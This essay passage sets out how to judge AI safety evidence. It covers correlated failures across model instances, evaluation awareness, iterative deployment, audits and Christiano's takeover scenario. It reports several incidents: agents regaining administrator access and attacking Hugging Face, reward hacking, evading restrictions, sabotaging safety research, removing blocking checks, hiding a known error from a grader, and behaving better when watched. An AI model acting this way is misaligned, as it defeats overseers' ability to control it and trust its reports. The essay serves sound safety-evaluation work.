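Some of the methods used for aircraft apply directly to AI models. An approver can list what the instances share, look for the conditions that trigger a failure, and check whether tests have covered the longest runs and the hardest tasks. Withdrawing a faulty version also works the same way and depends on equally good records. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work using the family of internal models involved in the attack. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. American Airlines had similar trouble working out which of its A320s had the faulty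 software.

The comparison is weaker for inputs. Testers of the 737's display software could have tried every runway in a database, but nobody can list every request that a language model might receive, or every document and web page it might read. Testers can only sample these inputs, concentrating on the dangerous ones, and a small change of wording may alter q(x).

Engineers can also compare aircraft software with a written specification. They could find the 787's counter in the code, work out when it would overflow, and replace it. A language model learns its behaviour from examples and rewards, and no line of code contains the tendency to set up a message board. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI points out that users sometimes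 want the model to find a shortcut, so even the developer may find it hard to specify which shortcuts are wrong.

The biggest difference from aircraft is that AI agents can communicate in ways that nobody designed, and can persuade each other to try something new. Flight-control computers exchange data only in formats that engineers have fixed. For AI agents, an approver therefore needs evidence that the barriers between instances work, including barriers in systems that seem unrelated to communication, such as a store of software packages.

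Those barriers also have to separate instances that run at different times. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping every running copy would not have prevented this, because the material would still have been in storage. Before counting a series of tests as separate observations, an approver should confirm that someone cleared away what each run left behind.

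## Judge what millions of AI interactions say about safety

A developer may record only a few dozen failures in hundreds of millions of interactions with a model. That can be good evidence that the model is reliable under ordinary conditions, yet almost no evidence about what happens when every copy encounters the same condition at once.

### A year with 36 failures

Suppose a developer runs a million instances of one model for a year. On an ordinary day, each instance has a 1 in 10 million chance of a serious failure, independently of the others. One rare condition would reach them all together, such as a misleading document in a news source that they all read. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on any given day, and half of the instances then fail. (These numbers are chosen for illustration and do not describe any real model.)

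The ordinary failures are easy to predict:

1,000,000 × 365 = 365 million instance-days

365,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 36.5 failures.

The probability that the rare condition does not arise all year is:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵ = 0.964, or about 96 per cent.

The developer will therefore most likely end the year with about 36 failures, which gives an estimated rate of:

36 ÷ 365,000,000 = about 1 in 10 million per instance-day.

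The 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.7 to 1.4 in 10 million. But the true average has to include the days on which the condition arises:

ordinary failures: 0.0000001

failures from the rare condition: 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

total: 0.0000501, or 501 in 10 million.

The true average is about 500 times the estimate, or about 18,300 failures a year. Nearly all of that average comes from the small chance that half a million instances fail in one day.

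The record doesn't show this. Its 36 failures fall on scattered days, as independent failures would, so an approver who looked for correlation would find none. Adding instances makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. With ten million instances, the interval would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.1 in 10 million, but five million instances would fail together when the condition arose.

For a condition that reaches everyone, the year contains 365 observations, one for each day. By the 3/T rule, a year without the condition shows only that its probability is below about 0.8 per cent a day. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, however many instances were running. Suppose an approver began the year thinking there was an even chance that the model had this weakness. After a year without the condition, Bayes' rule gives:

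0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 1) = 49 per cent.

### Questions to ask about a usage record

Developers publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in the company's monitoring of its own internal use, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses). Anthropic presents this figure as one part of a long assessment and does not claim that it proves the model safe. An approver who wants to rely on such a figure should ask five questions.

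1. Which conditions occurred? Anthropic's figure covers internal traffic, including some tests. The public will give the model requests and documents that the company's staff never do. An approver needs to know the longest run, the tools available, and how many instances could communicate.

2. Which important conditions did not occur? In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. Its September assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reflected what Anthropic called "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Few ordinary users set a model that kind of task.

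3. Would anyone have noticed a failure? Some of the cases that Anthropic found were visible only in the model's private reasoning, such as an answer that it had guessed but presented as a calculation. Users may even like a fault, as many liked the flattery of GPT-4o. A developer can check its monitoring by planting known failures. If the monitor finds only half of them, the true rate is probably at least twice the reported one.

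4. Did the version and its surroundings stay the same? The UK's AISI started several Claude models partway through a task in which the model was already sabotaging safety research. Mythos Preview went on with the sabotage in 1.7 per cent of cases, but the later Mythos 5 did so in 13.6 per cent. Opus 5 did so in only 0.1 per cent. A good record for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a change of instructions or tools can matter as much.

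5. Does the figure count interactions or distinct conditions? If a typical session has 200 completions and the model breaks a rule in just one of them, 1 in 10,000 completions becomes 1 in 50 sessions. Conversely, 10,000 people asking much the same thing on the same day provide little more evidence than a few of them would.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests can create conditions that have not arisen in ordinary use. But a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

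Suppose a model breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time when it takes a task to be real and 1 per cent of the time when it takes it to be a test. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests. It then breaks the rule in:

tests: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8 per cent of cases

real use: (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 10) = 9.55 per cent of cases.

The tests understate the problem by a factor of more than three. Running a million tests would not correct this, because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

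*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several measurements from 2025. Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent. During training, the share of cases in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test rose from 20 to 80 per cent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of some runs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that this model often worked out exactly what the test was for.

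In 2026, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. These scores can't be reliably compared directly with those from 2025 because the transcripts and questions were different. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

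An approver can't rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights. Tests and real conversations produced distinguishable patterns inside all six, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign of awareness. When models do mention being tested, the tests may still be unusable. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model because the model mentioned it so often.

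Anthropic reports that AISI had a similar difficulty with Opus 5. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of runs in AISI's main exercise. But when AISI showed it real records alongside synthetic copies, it told them apart 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the older Opus 4.7. AISI concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represented behaviour in use.

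A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the results only if it changes what the model does, and the change can go either way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's programming tool, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Success depended on which test the models thought they were taking. They succeeded in 61 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed the purpose, but in only 23 per cent of runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack. The researchers caution that they could match the tests to real cases only roughly.

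In a small experiment, a model behaved better when told it was being measured, which is the more worrying direction for the bias. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment measured its behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, developers will have to measure the bias again for each version.

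Anthropic measures how often recognising a test influences its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because an approver who knows neither can't correct the measured failure rate.

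Records of real use may have a related bias, because they cover only the interactions that the developer monitors. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that ten mostly older models followed a rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when researchers told them that someone might monitor their answers. The models chose between two responses to everyday dilemmas, so the effect may be smaller or larger in real work.

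### Whether wide deployment finds faults in time

Developers often argue that releasing models helps make AI safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, calls this iterative deployment. It assumes that AI will advance in fairly small steps, so that experience with each model helps make the next one safe. On that assumption, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and says it may restrict a riskier model to trusted users.

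OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that the company let some staff use. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up, a problem existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards several weeks later. But staff were using the model under monitoring during those weeks, and other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that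 same month.

The example of the million instances supports OpenAI's argument for ordinary failures. The first failure comes after ten days on average with a million instances in use, but would take 10,000 days, or 27 years, with 1,000. Each failure affects one instance, and the correction reaches all of them.

Running more instances, however, does not make the shared condition occur sooner. The average wait is 10,000 days with either 1,000 instances or a million, but the number that fail when it occurs rises from 500 to 500,000. Fixing the ordinary faults can also make the record more misleading. If the developer fixed them all, the next year would probably pass without a failure, although the true average failure rate would have fallen by only 0.2 per cent.

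In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a much larger version of this problem. He imagines a society that has handed more and more of its companies, police and armed forces to AI systems. Eventually, he writes, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In his scenario, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes some systems into situations unlike those they trained on. Their failures add to the disturbance, which makes other systems fail, and frightened people make matters worse. He warns that a society good at fixing small failures may never have a medium-sized one to alert it to the danger of a large one.

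Christiano also considered systems that seek influence. They would be useful and appear harmless while that was the best way to gain influence, and would stop once people could no longer recover control. He thought it "very plausible" that training would produce such systems by default, but said he did not know how common they would be.

An outside shock could arrive in any year, so each year without a collapse is weak evidence of safety. But if systems change their behaviour only when people can no longer stop them, that condition can't arise while people are still collecting the record. Years of good behaviour would then be no evidence of how the systems would act once it did arise, just as aircraft that airlines restarted every 120 days gave no evidence of what would happen on day 248.

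Growth also makes the outside shock more dangerous. Suppose the number of instances doubles every year, from a million in the first year to 512 million in the tenth. There is a 69 per cent chance that the rare condition does not arise in those ten years. If it does, 500,000 instances fail if it first arises in year one, compared with 256 million in year ten, when they may be doing far more important work.

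Some early commenters thought Christiano's account left out important risks. Wei Dai doubted that any single story could cover most of the danger. He added that economic pressure might lead AI systems to merge or become copies of one another, which would give them even more shared weaknesses. Carl Shulman objected that readers could miss the role of military force, since people could not fight back if the armies that mattered were automated.

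A more practical objection is about the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's statement inclined it to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The model in the example would meet that standard, because a year of use has produced no sign of the shared weakness.

The two sides differ mainly over how long people will be able to notice a failure and reverse it. OpenAI's method worked on the long-running model because the company could pause it and restore access later. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that after people delegate enough work to AI, "you’re not going to be able to roll back those changes". In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that a world with many AI systems at work could become hard for people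 to understand, which would also make failures harder to notice.

Nobody has observed the collapse Christiano describes, so we can only estimate its probability by argument. The Hugging Face incident fits parts of both accounts, since hundreds of instances misbehaved together but OpenAI still shut them down and learned from what they had done. Iterative deployment is a sound way to find faults whose first failures are small and reversible, but it can't establish that every fault fails that way at first.

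### Evidence that does not depend on waiting

A developer can create a condition deliberately instead of waiting for it. In the example, half of the instances fail when they meet the rare condition. If a tester exposed ten instances to it separately, the chance that all ten would pass is:

0.5¹⁰ = 1 in 1,024.

A tester who thought of the condition that triggers a fault could expose the fault in an afternoon with ten instances, though a million instances running for a year would probably not reveal it.

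Anthropic's main audit works on this principle. Anthropic says one model investigates another in about 1,600 scenarios, each run about twice. An approver should count this as roughly 1,600 conditions rather than 3,200. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model acted recklessly. But the judge is another Claude model, so it may overlook mistakes it would make itself.

These tests are also weaker if instances recognise them. If 90 per cent recognise the condition as a test and behave well, and half of the rest fail, only 5 per cent will fail overall, and all ten instances tested will pass about 60 per cent of the time. Making the tests more realistic is therefore worth the effort. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if its simulated tools respond inconsistently. Letting the model use real tools on an isolated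 computer, as Anthropic does in its main audit, removes some of those clues.

OpenAI also gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that used other people's credentials or removed checks that were blocking their progress. Such a search looks for conditions in which models are likely to fail, so it can find some that no random sample of users would have met. But the proportion of failures it finds is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

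Examining the model's internals can reveal things its answers leave out. Anthropic uses a tool that translates patterns inside the model into short descriptions. In one task, Opus 5 noticed that it was counting an expense twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to mention the overlap, but the final answer didn't mention it. The tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task had referred to a grader.

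Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The model might therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test.

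These methods are still hard to interpret. Anthropic applied its translation tool mainly to transcripts that other checks had already flagged, and most of them came from an early version of Opus 5, so the results do not give a failure rate for the released model. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between the internal signal for a test and what the model said about it.

A developer can also limit how many instances any one condition can reach, even without knowing what the condition is. Suppose that it divides the million instances into 100 groups of 10,000. The groups read different sources, receive updates at different times and can't exchange messages. If the rare condition now arises separately in each group, still with a 1 in 10,000 chance a day, it will reach one of them every 100 days on average:

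failures when it first arises: 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000, instead of 500,000

chance of a year without it: (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵⁰⁰ = 2.6 per cent, instead of 96 per cent.

Separating the groups doesn't change the average failure rate until someone corrects the fault. But the first failure does a hundredth of the damage and probably comes within the year, so the developer can correct the fault in the other 99 groups before the condition reaches them. Separation therefore gives the record much of the value it wrongly seemed to have when judged by the count of instance-days.

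This works against a misleading document or a faulty update, but not against a date or a war, which reaches every group however carefully the developer separates them. For those conditions, the developer can require human approval for irreversible actions, and organisations that use the model can keep enough trained people to run essential services without it. Christiano thought that reducing society's dependence on AI might be very expensive, and it will probably become more expensive the longer people have relied on the systems.
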